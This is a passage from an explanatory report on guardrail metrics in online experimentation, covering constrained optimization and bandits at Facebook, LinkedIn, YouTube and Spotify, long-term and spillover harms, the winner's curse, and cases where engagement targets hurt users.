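When results are noisy, nobody knows f*, the true target value of the best acceptable setting tested so far, because the apparent winner may have been lucky and may not meet the guardrails. Letham and colleagues therefore simulate many sets of true results that are consistent with the data. In each set, they find the best acceptable setting and calculate how much each candidate is expected to improve on it. They then test the candidate with the highest average expected improvement. Simpler methods use the model's best guess for f*, and in simulations they kept testing similar settings that had good target values but might have breached the guardrail. Letham and colleagues' method did better than three alternatives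 on three artificial problems and tied with one of them on a fourth.

Facebook's live test tuned six parameters of a system that selects content for ranking. Engineers first tested 31 settings spread across the possible range, then three that the rule proposed. The target and guardrail metrics conflicted strongly, with a correlation of about −0.78. One of the three proposals met the guardrail and beat both the existing setting and all 31 initial settings.

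In another test, Facebook tuned seven parameters of the compiler that runs its website code, to reduce processor time without raising peak memory use. The test replayed recorded traffic on separate machines, so no users were exposed to the changes. After 30 initial configurations and 70 proposed ones, the best configuration reduced processor time without using more memory. The median probability of meeting the memory limit rose from 0.77 among the initial configurations to 0.89 among the proposed ones.

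These results show that the method can find good settings with few tests, but they are weaker evidence that it protects users during the search. Engineers chose the 31 initial settings to cover the range, whether or not they would meet the guardrail, and a proposal with a 0.89 chance of meeting a limit could still breach it. A company that needs protection during the search would have to add a ramp-up or a safe bandit's floor.

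The acquisition rule also assumes that errors in predicting the target are independent of errors in predicting the guardrail. If the two metrics conflict, a setting that does better than predicted on the target is more likely to breach the guardrail, so the rule probably scores risky settings too highly. Letham and colleagues call this an open problem.

Simulations can reduce the number of live tests. Letham and Bakshy (2019), in *Combining online and offline tests to improve News Feed ranking*, report tuning up to 20 parameters with as few as 40 live tests. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) explains that even a simple, biased simulator helps, because the model can learn from a few live results how simulated outcomes differ from real ones.

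### LinkedIn's automatic tuning

LinkedIn used a similar model to tune its feed continuously. *Online parameter selection for web-based ranking problems* (2018) describes a formula that scores each item by the predicted chance of a "viral action" (a like, comment or share), plus weighted predictions of general engagement and job applications. The software searches for the weights that produce the most viral actions without lowering either of the other two metrics by more than 1 percent.

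It combines these aims into one function:

f(x) = V(x) + λ₁ × S(G₁(x) − floor₁) + λ₂ × S(G₂(x) − floor₂)

Here x is the set of weights, V is the rate of viral actions, and G₁ and G₂ are the guardrail metrics. S is close to 1 when a metric is above its floor and close to 0 when it is below. The paper calls λ₁ and λ₂ Lagrangian weights, but they work as fixed bonuses for meeting the constraints. If the bonuses are large enough, no gain in viral actions can make up for losing a bonus, so each constraint acts almost as a veto.

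Every hour, the software recalculates the metrics and updates a probability distribution over where the best weights lie. When a member opens the feed, Thompson sampling draws a set of weights from that distribution. The draw depends on the member's ID, so refreshing the page doesn't reshuffle the feed. The system also tries random weights from the whole range with a small probability, because it could otherwise settle on weights that are better only than similar ones. *Adaptive Rate of Convergence of Thompson Sampling for Gaussian Process Optimization* (2017) warns of this risk when measurements are noisy. In one LinkedIn run, two early peaks disappeared after further exploration, and a different one proved best.

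The algorithm took 36 hours to complete a search that had taken engineers seven days by hand. But the 1 percent limit applies only to the final weights, so members who receive random weights during the search may get a feed that breaches it.

LinkedIn has to keep tuning its weights because the best values change. KDnuggets' *Autotuning for Multi-Objective Optimization on LinkedIn’s Feed Ranking* (2020), written by the company's engineers, explains that just retraining a prediction model can shift the best balance between clicks and comments, because training includes random steps. LinkedIn also balances several metrics in its notifications, and Gupta and Ouyang list sessions, clicks and the number of messages sent.

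### Recent deployments at YouTube and LinkedIn

YouTube's system corrects the ranking formula whenever another change pushes a guardrail metric down. Chang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ACT*, look for the smallest adjustment that meets every floor:

minimize w₁² + … + wₙ², subject to Sᵢ(w) ≥ floorᵢ for every guardrail i

where wᵢ is the extra weight on guardrail metric i. In a small share of requests, YouTube shows two randomly chosen videos in prominent positions and records how people respond. For each possible set of weights, the software works out which video in each pair would rank higher, then averages the guardrail metric over the winners. It repeats the search about once a day, both for the main product and for every experimental version.

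Chang and colleagues ran a live test of a ranking model version that they knew would lower one guardrail metric. The metric fell by 13.4 percent with a fixed weight and by 2.25 percent with the automatic weight. The smaller loss was still nearly three times the 0.8 percent change that routine retraining typically causes. One likely reason is that the software checks the floors with estimates from the random pairs. Across 100 past experiments, these estimates had a correlation of 0.82 with the live results, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained.

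Every experiment gets its own correction, so a team can't raise the target metric simply by letting a guardrail metric fall. The formula restores the guardrail by reducing the gain in the target, which is where most of the damage shows up.

LinkedIn's newer system decides which marketing messages to show members in the feed. In *From Prediction to Incrementality*, Wei, Bencina and colleagues (2026) estimate how much each message would change a member's behavior compared with sending nothing. This avoids spending money on people who would have bought anyway. Thompson sampling adds random variation that reflects the model's uncertainty, and an optimizer then assigns messages to tens of millions of members while keeping totals such as cost within limits.

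Prices make that calculation manageable. Once the optimizer has set a price λₖ for each shared limit k, it can treat each member almost separately. In simplified form, it chooses the message with the largest value of

estimated benefit − λ₁ × (use of limit 1) − λ₂ × (use of limit 2) − …

and sends nothing if no message is worth its cost. If the calculation doesn't finish in time, the system reuses the previous prices, which achieve over 99 percent of the best possible result when conditions are stable.

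An assigned message may never appear if the member doesn't return or another advertiser wins the space. A separate controller therefore compares actual spending with the plan and adjusts the next round's cost limit. An early test without these controls was misleading. The new system delivered fewer messages than the old one, so comparing total bookings penalized it even if it chose better recipients.

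In an eight-week randomized test with matched delivery, the new system raised LinkedIn's main measure of long-term value by 7.2 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 14.1 percent, so the true gain could be very small. Wei and colleagues report no live results for the guardrails. The live test in *Guardrailed Uplift Targeting* (Sapru, 2025) has the same gap. The paper's method for choosing customer offers raised revenue by 0.36 percent, but that application ran without any added constraints. The published evidence that these systems raise their target metrics is stronger than the evidence that they keep other metrics above their floors.

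### Separating the optimizer from the judge

LinkedIn's eight-week test follows a principle that Spotify applies throughout the company. Zhao and Schultzberg (2026) argue in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* that the company has to test a bandit that personalizes a product like any other feature.

On a checkout page, for example, a bandit might choose a button for each shopper based on the shopper's age, location and cart contents. Because different buttons suit different people, the company tests whether the bandit does better than showing everyone the same button, rather than which button is best overall. It randomly assigns some shoppers to the bandit and others to the fixed button or to an earlier version of the bandit.

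Spotify therefore builds bandits with its machine-learning tools and evaluates them with its experimentation platform, partly because recommendation models need quick responses and detailed user data, which experimentation tools rarely provide. Zhao and Schultzberg also warn that building and evaluating bandits in one tool creates confusing dependencies, because one part of the tool ends up evaluating another.

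A randomized comparison with fixed traffic shares also has statistical advantages. A bandit changes the share of traffic that each option gets, so pooling its results can produce the same reversals as a ramp-up. An option that starts badly by chance also gets fewer visitors, which leaves less data to correct its low estimate. Statisticians can adjust for these problems, but fixed shares mostly avoid them. The randomized comparison also lets the company run non-inferiority tests on metrics that the bandit ignores.

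*Designing for the Next Click* (2026) describes a bandit that reordered rows of products on a shopping page to raise the share of people who clicked. For almost two weeks, the company split 30 percent of its traffic evenly between the bandit and a fixed order. It also measured purchases and additions to carts, which could have shown whether the bandit was attracting clicks without helping people buy.

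Separating the bandit from the test that evaluates it works only if the test uses different evidence from the bandit. If the bandit maximizes viewing time and the test also measures only viewing time, a positive result shows that the bandit increased viewing time, but not that users are better off. The result also goes out of date because the bandit keeps learning after the test ends. A company can keep checking by leaving a holdout group on the fixed version. Neither using different evidence nor keeping a holdout fully solves interference between the two groups.

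### Where the constraints fail

Many guardrail signals arrive long after the bandit has acted. Suppose 10,000 people a day open the subscription page, and refund requests take a month to come in. A bandit that counts only subscriptions could send nearly 300,000 people to a harmful page before the company has a month of refund data. The bandit could instead count each new subscription as a failure until its refund period ends. This would preserve the conservative bandit's guarantee but keep the new page at 5 percent of traffic for a month.

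Random exploration helps engineers study outcomes that take longer to appear. In *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026), a bandit that chose among five push notifications sent 10 percent of its traffic to messages picked at random. The engineers could use that unbiased sample to compare definitions of success. But users in the sample keep receiving random messages even after the evidence favors one of the five.

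Waiting for slow outcomes also makes a system more vulnerable to drift, a gradual or sudden change in user behavior. LinkedIn waits at least 30 days after each message period to see whether members buy, so the newest training examples for its marketing model start at least 38 days before the model runs. The model may therefore be trained on customers whose needs have since changed.

Standard guarantees often assume that conditions stay the same, as Badanidiyuru and colleagues do explicitly. Suppose the new subscription page converts 12 percent of its first 100,000 visitors and then breaks, so nobody can subscribe. A bandit that averages all past results would show the broken page to about 20,000 more people before its average fell to the old page's 10 percent. An ordinary alarm would catch the failure far sooner, because the chance that 100 visitors in a row don't subscribe on a working page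 is about three in a million. Giving recent data more weight also helps, but it leaves less data for each estimate, which widens the confidence intervals.

A wrong model can lead an algorithm to violate a constraint even when conditions are stable. In the example of enlarging the picture on the subscription page, the safe bandit assumes that each step has the same effect. If the fifth step pushes the subscribe button off the screen, conversion could fall sharply at a size the algorithm had classified as safe. According to the account on KDnuggets, LinkedIn's engineers found that a simulator built from historical data could not reliably predict how new weights would perform on the live feed.

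Predictions from old data are especially doubtful when people respond to the new policy. Shekhar and Howard (2026), in *Decision Support for Marketplace Policies under Incomplete Evidence*, studied a rule for raising minimum prices in advertising auctions. When they replayed recorded auctions, the rule raised revenue by 47.7 percent and passed their guardrails. But the replay held every bid fixed, so passing the guardrails is little evidence of how advertisers would react. Shekhar and Howard recommended a live test before launch because advertisers might lower their bids or run out of money sooner. They did not run that test, so their study doesn't show whether a launch would have failed.

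Constraints can also hold on average while allowing serious harm at particular times. After a million visits to the old subscription page, the conservative bandit has a budget of 5,000 subscriptions. The constraint would then allow it to show about 53,000 people in a row a page that converts nobody. A well-designed bandit would normally abandon such a page sooner, but the constraint wouldn't require it to.

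Chen, Cai and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond the Click-Through Rate*, study an algorithm that chooses web links to raise revenue while keeping their attractiveness above a minimum. They prove that the total shortfall from this minimum grows no faster than √(T ln T) over T choices. As T rises from 10,000 to a million, the bound per choice falls by almost 90 percent, but the bound on the total still grows twelvefold. That growth may be acceptable if the result is a few dull links, but not if the constraint guards against a harm where each case matters.

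A new rule can also meet a guardrail on an average while harming some users. Suppose 95 percent of video uploads succeed under the current rule, and the guardrail requires a new rule to keep at least 98 percent of that rate, or 93.1 percent. The new rule raises the success rate to 97 percent for the 90 percent of users who have fast connections and lowers it to 65 percent for the rest. The overall rate is 93.8 percent, so the new rule passes. Facebook's upload bandit instead applied its reliability floor to each upload, so gains for some users could not offset failures for others. This requires a separate prediction for every combination of video, device and connection, and those predictions are least reliable for rare combinations.

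## Delayed, spillover and accumulated harm

A guardrail test usually compares two groups for a week or two and tests one change at a time. Even when run correctly, it can miss harm that takes months to develop, affects people outside the treatment group, or accumulates from many losses too small to detect separately.

### How Google measured learned ad blindness

If a search engine shows more ads, revenue can rise the same day. If the extra ads are poor, people gradually learn to ignore ads, and a two-week test captures most of the gain and little of the loss. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, call this ads blindness. At Google, they found that users' willingness to click approached its new level along a roughly exponential curve:

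loss after t days = L × (1 − e^(−rt))

where L is the final loss and r is the speed of learning.

Suppose extra ads raise revenue by 5 percent immediately but eventually reduce clicks per ad by 8 percent, with half of that fall in the first 30 days. A two-week test would show a revenue gain of about 3.8 percent. Revenue would drop below its original level after about 39 days and eventually settle 3.4 percent below it.

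Running the test longer doesn't isolate what people learn, because the immediate effect of the ads also changes with the seasons and other updates to the system. Google's first solution was a post-period. After months of showing the two groups different ads, the researchers showed both the same ads. Any remaining difference in clicking had to come from what people had learned earlier.

A post-period gives no results until the treatment ends, so the researchers added a second group that also saw the extra ads. They picked a new set of browsers for this group each day from a large pool that otherwise got the usual ads. Both groups saw the same ads that day, but only the original group had months of experience with them. The difference between the groups therefore tracked the learning as it happened.

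In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and colleagues (2015) attribute ad blindness to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked and of the pages those ads led to. Google built a model that predicts long-term effects from short-term quality measures, and cut the number of ads in its mobile search results by about 50 percent over two years. Hohnhold and colleagues report that this benefited both users and the business. The model rests on few data points because each one required a study of about three months, and they found the effects of changes to the page's design much harder to predict.

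Ad load matters less on some platforms. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026) hid 82 percent of ads from Facebook users, who then spent only 6 percent more time there. Replacing targeted ads with untargeted ones sharply reduced ad clicks and long-run engagement, which fits Google's finding that ad quality matters.

Complete reversals also seem uncommon. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom did not consider reversals a common concern. In 200 Netflix tests, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95 percent of the time. But two months is too short for some harms to appear, and companies tend to stop experiments early when the results are obviously bad. The experts expected more reversals from changes to content quality, pricing and aggressive monetization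 in games.

### Predicting the long term from the short term

A company that can't wait months for each result can try to predict it. A surrogate index combines several short-term measurements into a forecast of a long-term outcome, using historical data. The estimated long-term effect is then

average forecast in the treatment group − average forecast in the control group

Suppose that in the video app's records, a 1 percent rise in early viewing time goes with a 0.3 percent rise in visits six months later, and a 1 percent rise in early visits goes with a 0.6 percent rise. A new feed raises viewing time by 1 percent and lowers early visits by 0.1 percent. The predicted effect on visits six months later is a gain of 0.24 percent (0.3 − 0.06).

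This forecast assumes surrogacy and comparability, which *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) illustrates with subscription discounts. Surrogacy means a discount affects later retention and revenue only through things the company measures early, such as how much subscribers read. Comparability means early behavior predicts later behavior the same way in the experiment as in the historical data.

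A permanent change to a feed keeps affecting people after early measurements end, so those measurements can't capture its whole effect. People with more free time also tend to watch more and keep using the service longer, which makes viewing time look more important for retention than it is. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that short-term engagement can rise while long-term retention falls, a pattern statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

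Optimizing a short-term metric can also break its past relationship with a long-term one. One expert in the workshop gave the example of a team that finds that activity on day 7 correlates with activity on day 60, then sends everyone a notification every seven days. The notifications raise day 7 activity without creating the interest that used to produce it.

Sigerson and colleagues recommend learning these relationships from past experiments where possible. In *Many Hands Make Light Work*, Hartog, Lei and colleagues (2026) do this with 196 experiments from the delivery company DoorDash. For each new test, their method finds past experiments whose effects followed a similar early path and uses them to predict the effect on day 55 from the first 20 days. They report better predictions than comparable surrogate methods. Daily effects were steadier than daily outcomes because a swing in demand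 affects both groups at once. However, few companies have that many long experiments, and the workshop's experts found it hard to beat the much simpler method of using the short-term effect on the same metric as the forecast.

### Shipping an AI feature on offline evals alone

Teams that build AI features can use offline evals as a faster substitute for A/B tests. An offline eval scores a new version on a fixed set of sample prompts, often with another AI model as the judge, before any user sees it. In the Spotify post *When Can You Ship on Offline Evals Alone?*, Schultzberg notes that evals take hours, while A/B tests often take days or weeks.

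*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026), the research paper behind the post, explains that before skipping the A/B test, a team would have to know that past changes of the same kind that raised the eval score also tended to raise the online metric. Knowing that the judge agrees with human graders isn't enough.

Noise can hide this link. In Schultzberg's worked example, an invented customer-support agent, true eval effects explain 60 percent of the variation in true online effects. But a team sees only estimates, and part of their variation is chance. Real differences account for 80 percent of the variation in the eval estimates and 50 percent of the variation in the online estimates. The team would therefore observe a link of

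0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

and might discard a useful eval. Subtracting the known noise from the observed variation corrects this on average. The corrected figure is still imprecise: in simulations with 200 past changes, a true link of 50 percent and as much noise as signal, it was typically off by about 17 percentage points.

Even with a 60 percent link between the eval score and the online metric, the team can skip the A/B test for only 20 percent of changes. If it accepts a 10 percent risk of harming the online metric, the rule is to ship changes that raise the eval score by at least 2.94 percentage points and drop those that lower it by at least 3.02. A link to one metric doesn't protect the others, so the team would need separate evidence for each guardrail.

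A biased judge is a worse problem because adding sample prompts doesn't reduce the bias. Suppose 63 percent of the old version's answers are good and 65 percent of the new version's are. The judge passes 90 percent of the old version's good answers but only 87 percent of the new version's, perhaps because of their style, and it passes 5 percent of bad answers from either. The measured share of good answers would fall by 0.25 percentage points, even though the true share rose by 2. People can detect this bias by grading a sample of answers from both versions.

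Once the team starts shipping changes based on eval scores, it stops collecting the online results that would show whether the link between the two is weakening. Schultzberg proposes A/B testing a random share of the changes that would otherwise ship on eval scores alone.

Schultzberg also tried the method on 183 headline tests from the website Upworthy. The eval rated how clearly each headline conveyed what readers would get, and it explained only about 2 percent of the variation in effects on clicks. The rule's shipping threshold was a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, which no change could reach, so every change went to an A/B test. The rule was safe with an unsuitable eval, but this trial doesn't show how it would perform with a good one.

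### Spillover in Airbnb's fee experiment

Listings on Airbnb compete for the same guests. Suppose a test raises fees on half of 2,000 listings, and each half would otherwise get 1,000 bookings. The treated listings lose 60 bookings because 50 guests leave the site and 10 book an untreated listing instead. The treated half then has 940 bookings and the untreated half has 1,010, so the measured loss is 70. If every listing had the higher fee, those 10 guests would have no cheaper listing to switch to. Some might book anyway, so the loss in each half would be between 50 and 60.

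Holtz, Lobel and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization*, measured this bias in a real fee increase on Airbnb. They grouped similar listings into clusters. In a random 25 percent of clusters, they assigned fees listing by listing. In the rest, they assigned the same fee to every listing in a cluster, so fewer close competitors had different fees.

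The listing-by-listing test showed a loss of 0.345 bookings per listing. The clustered test showed a loss about 20 percent lower, at roughly 0.28. The bias in the listing-by-listing test may be larger than this difference, because guests can still switch between clusters.

Interference exaggerated the harm here, which could lead a company to reject an acceptable change. It can also exaggerate benefits. A pricing tool that helps treated hosts take bookings from other hosts looks like a success even if total bookings don't change. In other cases, such as the feed that changes what creators make, interference hides harm.

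Randomizing by cluster requires a larger sample than randomizing individual listings because outcomes within a cluster tend to be correlated. With m listings per cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the required sample grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For clusters of 50 listings and a correlation of 0.1, that is nearly six times as many listings.

An alternative is to switch the whole market between versions at random times. Holtz and colleagues advise against this for Airbnb, where guests may take days or weeks to book and so see both versions.

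### ESGUARD's allowance for bias

Some companies can't avoid spillovers because the decision itself involves them. On the ride-hailing platform in *Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference*, incentives in one city zone draw drivers from neighboring zones, so an incentive plan can raise total trips while worsening service where riders already wait longest. The paper's guardrail limits how many trips those underserved zones can lose.

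The platform first collects data by assigning incentives to zones at random in many 30-minute rounds. To judge a plan, it may need to know how a zone fares when four of its six neighbors have incentives, but often no round matches that pattern exactly. In simulations of six months of data, exact matches existed for only 17 to 19 percent of plans.

The paper's method, ESGUARD, fits a straight line to rounds in which a similar share of neighbors had incentives. This introduces bias if the true relationship is curved. If M is the largest plausible curvature, the error for one fitted value is at most

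(M / 2) × Σ |wᵣ| × (gap in round r)²

where the gap is the difference between the share of neighbors with incentives in that round and under the plan, and wᵣ is the round's weight in the estimate. Doubling every gap, with the same weights, makes the bound four times as large. ESGUARD adds up these bounds over the underserved zones and calculates

lower limit = estimated effect − bias bound − allowance for chance

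A plan passes only if this limit is no worse than the tolerated loss. Suppose the platform tolerates a loss of five trips per round, and a plan has an estimated loss of one trip, a chance allowance of three and a bias bound of two. The lower limit is −1 − 3 − 2 = −6, so the plan fails, although it would pass at −4 without the bias bound. ESGUARD picks the passing plan with the largest estimated gain, or keeps the status quo if no plan passes with a positive gain. The chance allowance covers all plans at once, so it remains valid after ESGUARD picks the best-looking one.

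The researchers tested ESGUARD in a simulator built from 3.1 million New York trips. When spillovers hurt only the underserved zones, two of the 3,571 plans it selected (0.06 percent) breached the guardrail. A rule that used the estimates alone breached it in 16 percent of its selections. That rule made no allowance for random error or bias, so the gap overstates what the bias bound achieved. A better comparison is how often the lower limits held for every plan at once. For every estimation method tested, they did so less than the intended 95 percent of the time without the bias bound and at least 95 percent of the time with it.

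ESGUARD's guarantee assumes that only a zone's immediate neighbors affect that zone, so spillovers from farther away can invalidate the guarantee. ESGUARD also estimates the maximum curvature with a rule of thumb, which could set M too low. Because it measures effects within each half hour, it can't detect drivers gradually moving to different parts of the city.

### Two hundred small losses

If each of 200 launches truly lowers visits by 0.02 percent, the total loss is

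1 − 0.9998²⁰⁰ = 3.9 percent

Yet each loss is only a twenty-fifth of a 0.5 percent margin, so an adequately sized non-inferiority test would usually pass every launch.

Small effects on a guardrail metric accumulate when launches tend to push it in the same direction, which is likely if the metric conflicts with the target, as in Facebook's tuning test. Small random gains and losses would mostly cancel out.

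A tighter margin is impractical because a non-inferiority test with a 0.02 percent margin and 80 percent power would need about 1.2 billion users per group, assuming the same variation in visits as before. To limit the total loss from 200 launches to 1 percent, a company would need an even smaller margin for each launch.

### The winner's curse

Companies may not notice the accumulated loss because their records make past launches look better than they were. Lucky results are more likely to pass the test, so the chosen version's estimate tends to exceed its true effect. *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives this tendency as one of several definitions of the winner's curse.

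Suppose a feature truly adds 0.1 minutes of daily viewing, and the standard error is also 0.1. The result reaches significance only about 17 percent of the time, and the significant estimates average 0.25 minutes. If teams test 100 such features and ship those with significant results, they ship about 17, claim a total gain of 4.2 minutes and deliver 1.7. Chou and colleagues point out that this upward bias would remain even with infinitely many experiments, as long as each had a limited number of users.

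The same selection affects guardrails, producing the "safe" winner's curse that Alcain and colleagues describe. Suppose a change truly lowers visits by 0.3 percent, and the team tests it on one million users per group with a 0.5 percent margin. The change passes about one time in six, and the estimates from passing tests average a 0.12 percent gain. If the team added up the recorded effects of such launches, a declining metric would appear to rise.

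Shrinkage corrects the estimates by pulling them toward zero. In its simplest form,

corrected effect = estimate × v / (v + s²)

where v is the variance of true effects in past experiments and s is the new test's standard error. If v equals s², the correction halves the estimate.

Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, use a version of shrinkage that reduces very large effects less. They tested it on 167 Meta experiments that the company had repeated with new users. Their correction reduced the average gap between the first result and the repeat by 21 percent. Part of the remaining gap is noise in the repeats, which no correction can remove. Repeating every experiment would be more reliable, but Mudd and colleagues call large-scale replication prohibitively expensive.

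Rewarding teams for their reported wins makes the problem worse. *Incentive Alignment in Online Experimentation* (2026) finds that the conflict between a team's reported results and the product's true value can make an entire experimentation program worthless. One remedy is to split each test's data, as Netflix did, but this leaves less data for each decision. Shrinkage uses all the data and discourages teams from launching changes with a negative expected value.

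### Checking the total with a holdout

Keeping a holdout group of users on the old version of everything avoids the need to add up estimates from individual experiments. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis describes Facebook's holdout group as a way to measure the combined long-term effect of many experiments.

In the video app, a 5 percent holdout would easily reveal a 3.9 percent loss of visits, though none of the 200 tests could have measured its own share of that loss. If the teams' reports added up to a 2 percent gain, the company would know that this total was too high by about six percentage points.

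Sigerson and colleagues report that badges on Pinterest, small markers that typically signal new activity, at first raised daily active users by 7 percent, but the gain fell to 2.5 percent in an experiment that lasted over a year. A company that had recorded the first figure would have claimed nearly three times the lasting benefit. Statistical shrinkage can't correct this error because the effect itself changed over time. In a long Facebook holdout on feed-quality rules, the effect reversed direction between one month and two years.

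A holdout measures the combined loss from a set of launches but doesn't show which launches caused it. Separate holdouts for the feed, notifications and ads would narrow down the cause, though each would contain fewer people. Holdouts also miss harms that reach both the people in the holdout and everyone else, such as a decline in the videos creators make.

### What the remedies cost

| Remedy | Time | Traffic | Benefit withheld or harm risked |
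|---|---|---|---|
| Google's daily comparison | About three months per study | A fixed group and a much larger pool | Some users may see worse ads for months |
| Surrogate index | A normal test, once the index exists | Some long experiments to check it | Those experiments delay good changes for some users |
| Offline eval with audits | Hours for changes it can settle | A/B tests for audits and unclear cases | Audited improvements reach some users later |
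| Cluster randomization | Longer if traffic is limited | Often several times more users | Good changes take longer to launch |
| ESGUARD | Six months of rounds in the main simulation | Random incentives throughout | No gain in the quarter of runs that kept the status quo |
| Shrinkage | Almost none | None beyond the original tests | Some real gains look too small to ship |
| Holdout | Months or years | Perhaps 5 percent of users | Those users miss every improvement |

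Google's design can require a very large pool. If a million people see the extra ads every day, and the comparison group should see them on only one day in 50, the pool must contain 50 million people.

The total loss to users from a holdout can be small. If a year of launches steadily raises the app's value by 4 percent, people in the holdout miss an average of 2 percent over the year. If they make up 5 percent of users, the loss is 0.1 percent of the app's total value to users. Engineers also have to keep the old version working. The company can spread the burden by choosing a new group each year, but that group starts from the current version, so the comparison no longer includes harm from earlier years' launches.

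## Failures in search engines and social feeds

When a target metric rises while users become worse off, the company has usually made one of three mistakes. It never measured the harm, measured it too late to affect the decision, or measured it in time and overruled the warning. The first mistake calls for a new metric, the second for a longer test or a better early proxy, and the third for a change in who makes the decision.

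| Case | What the company optimized | What got worse | How it came to light | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bing's faulty experiment | Queries and revenue | Search results | Engineers found a bug | Never measured by the target |
| Amazon's pop-up ads | Short-term revenue | Customer satisfaction, later revenue | Longer-term analysis | Measured too late |
| YouTube | Clicks, then watch time | Viewers' satisfaction | The company's own review | Never measured, until surveys |
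| Facebook's 2018 feed | Comments, reactions and reshares | Quality of news and politics | Leaked internal research | Measured and overruled |
| Twitter | Predicted engagement | Anger, and the value of political tweets to readers | Outside audit | Apparently never measured by the ranking |
| Instagram and teenagers | Engagement and time spent | Sleep, safety and mental health, according to a court | Lawsuits | Measured, but how far the company overruled it is disputed |

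### Bing's profitable bug

*Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng et al., 2012) describes an experiment in which a bug gave Bing's users very poor search results. Distinct queries per user rose by more than 10 percent, and revenue per user rose by more than 30 percent. Bing's executives wanted a larger share of all searches and more revenue per search, so the bug looked like a success by their main measures.

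The broken search results caused both gains. People who couldn't find what they wanted searched again, which raised the query count. They also clicked more ads, because the ads were more relevant by comparison.

To find a better target, the researchers split the query count into three parts:

queries per month = users × sessions per user × queries per session

A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity. An experiment can't use the number of users as its target, because the random split determines how many people are in each group. Queries per session is ambiguous, since a rise can mean that people are struggling and a fall can mean that they have given up. Bing therefore made sessions per user a key component of its overall evaluation criterion. It still wanted to raise revenue, but only without reducing engagement metrics such as sessions per user.

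If 1,000 people each have five sessions a month with two queries per session, they make 10,000 queries a month. A bug that worsens search results and raises queries per session to 2.2 immediately raises the total to 11,000. If the poor results later reduce sessions to 4.5 a month per person, the total falls to 9,900, and it falls further if some people leave.

Neither of the executives' metrics measured whether people found what they were looking for. The bug was easy to recognize as harmful because the results were obviously bad. A deliberate change that made results only slightly worse could have produced smaller gains in the same metrics, and a team might have shipped it.

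An alarm for suspiciously good results can catch some of these cases. In *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, Kohavi describes a Bing test of a new ad title layout that triggered a "revenue-too-high" alert within hours. Such alerts usually indicate a serious fault, like recording revenue twice or showing only the ads on a page, but this 12 percent revenue gain was real. It was worth over $100 million a year in the United States and did not significantly harm key user metrics. Engineers investigating such an alert need other metrics to determine whether the gain is real or the result of a fault.

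Metrics can also make a good change look bad. Dmitriev and colleagues describe an MSN test that moved a group of links higher up the page. The share of displays that led to a click fell by 40 percent because displays rose by 200 percent while clicks rose by 74 percent. Revenue increased, and clicks on the page as a whole barely changed. Microsoft therefore recommends showing the two parts of a ratio separately, much as Bing's engineers did with the query count.

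Greg Linden recalls on the blog glinden (2012) that pop-up ads won Amazon's A/B tests because they raised revenue in the very short term. Amazon kept the ads up for months, until staff could show that they were reducing long-term customer happiness and revenue. Amazon was already measuring revenue, so it needed a longer comparison, such as a holdout, more than a new metric.

### YouTube's move from clicks to satisfaction

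YouTube changed its recommendation target twice, each time fixing a problem with the previous target. Its early recommendations favored videos that people were likely to click. A click counted the same whether the person left after ten seconds or watched to the end, so the system rewarded misleading titles and preview images.

In 2012, YouTube began to favor watch time. Cristos Goodrow, who led engineering for its recommendations, wrote in a 2021 company post that views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube accepted the drop because it thought people were getting more value from the videos they watched. A strict guardrail on views would have blocked the change. Companies need to be able to replace a bad metric even when doing so lowers the old one.

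Watch time reduced the reward for clickbait, but it included hours that viewers regretted as well as hours they valued. YouTube started asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counted only time spent on videos rated four or five as "valued watch time". Few people answer surveys, so the company trained a model to predict how everyone else would have answered.

Surveys have limits too. The people who answer may differ from those who don't, and the predicted ratings are still a proxy metric. A larger problem is that viewers can rate only their own experience. Someone who enjoys a video of false medical advice may give it five stars, and the rating won't reflect what happens if that person follows the advice. YouTube handles some of this separately. In 2019, it started to limit recommendations of "borderline content", which comes close to breaking its rules. It later reported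 a 70 percent drop in the time Americans spent watching such videos through recommendations from channels they didn't subscribe to.

Critics say YouTube's recommendations still promote videos people don't want. In a 2021 study by the Mozilla Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, volunteers reported videos they regretted watching, and YouTube had recommended 71 percent of them. The study does not show how common such videos are, because the volunteers chose to take part and decided what to report. The 71 percent figure may also be high simply because people find most of the videos they watch through recommendations.

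Some critics also argued that YouTube's algorithm led people down "rabbit holes" toward extreme political videos. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) cites later studies which found that people often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites. These findings weaken the claim that the algorithm created their interest, though it may still have strengthened that interest.

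### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook announced that its feed would favor posts that prompted conversation, especially between friends and family. The company worried that people were passively watching videos and commenting less. Its new target was "meaningful social interactions", or MSI.

Drawing on leaked internal documents, Hagey and Horwitz (2021) of the Wall Street Journal described Facebook's scoring system in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text five, and a significant comment or a reshare with added text 30. Facebook adjusted these points for how closely the people involved were connected.

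Suppose Facebook expects a family photo to attract 100 likes and two long comments. Before the adjustment for closeness, the photo scores 100 + 60 = 160. A political post expected to attract 20 likes, 30 angry reactions and 12 long comments scores 20 + 150 + 360 = 530. The formula gives an argument between strangers the same points as a friendly conversation, so only the adjustment for closeness favors the photo.

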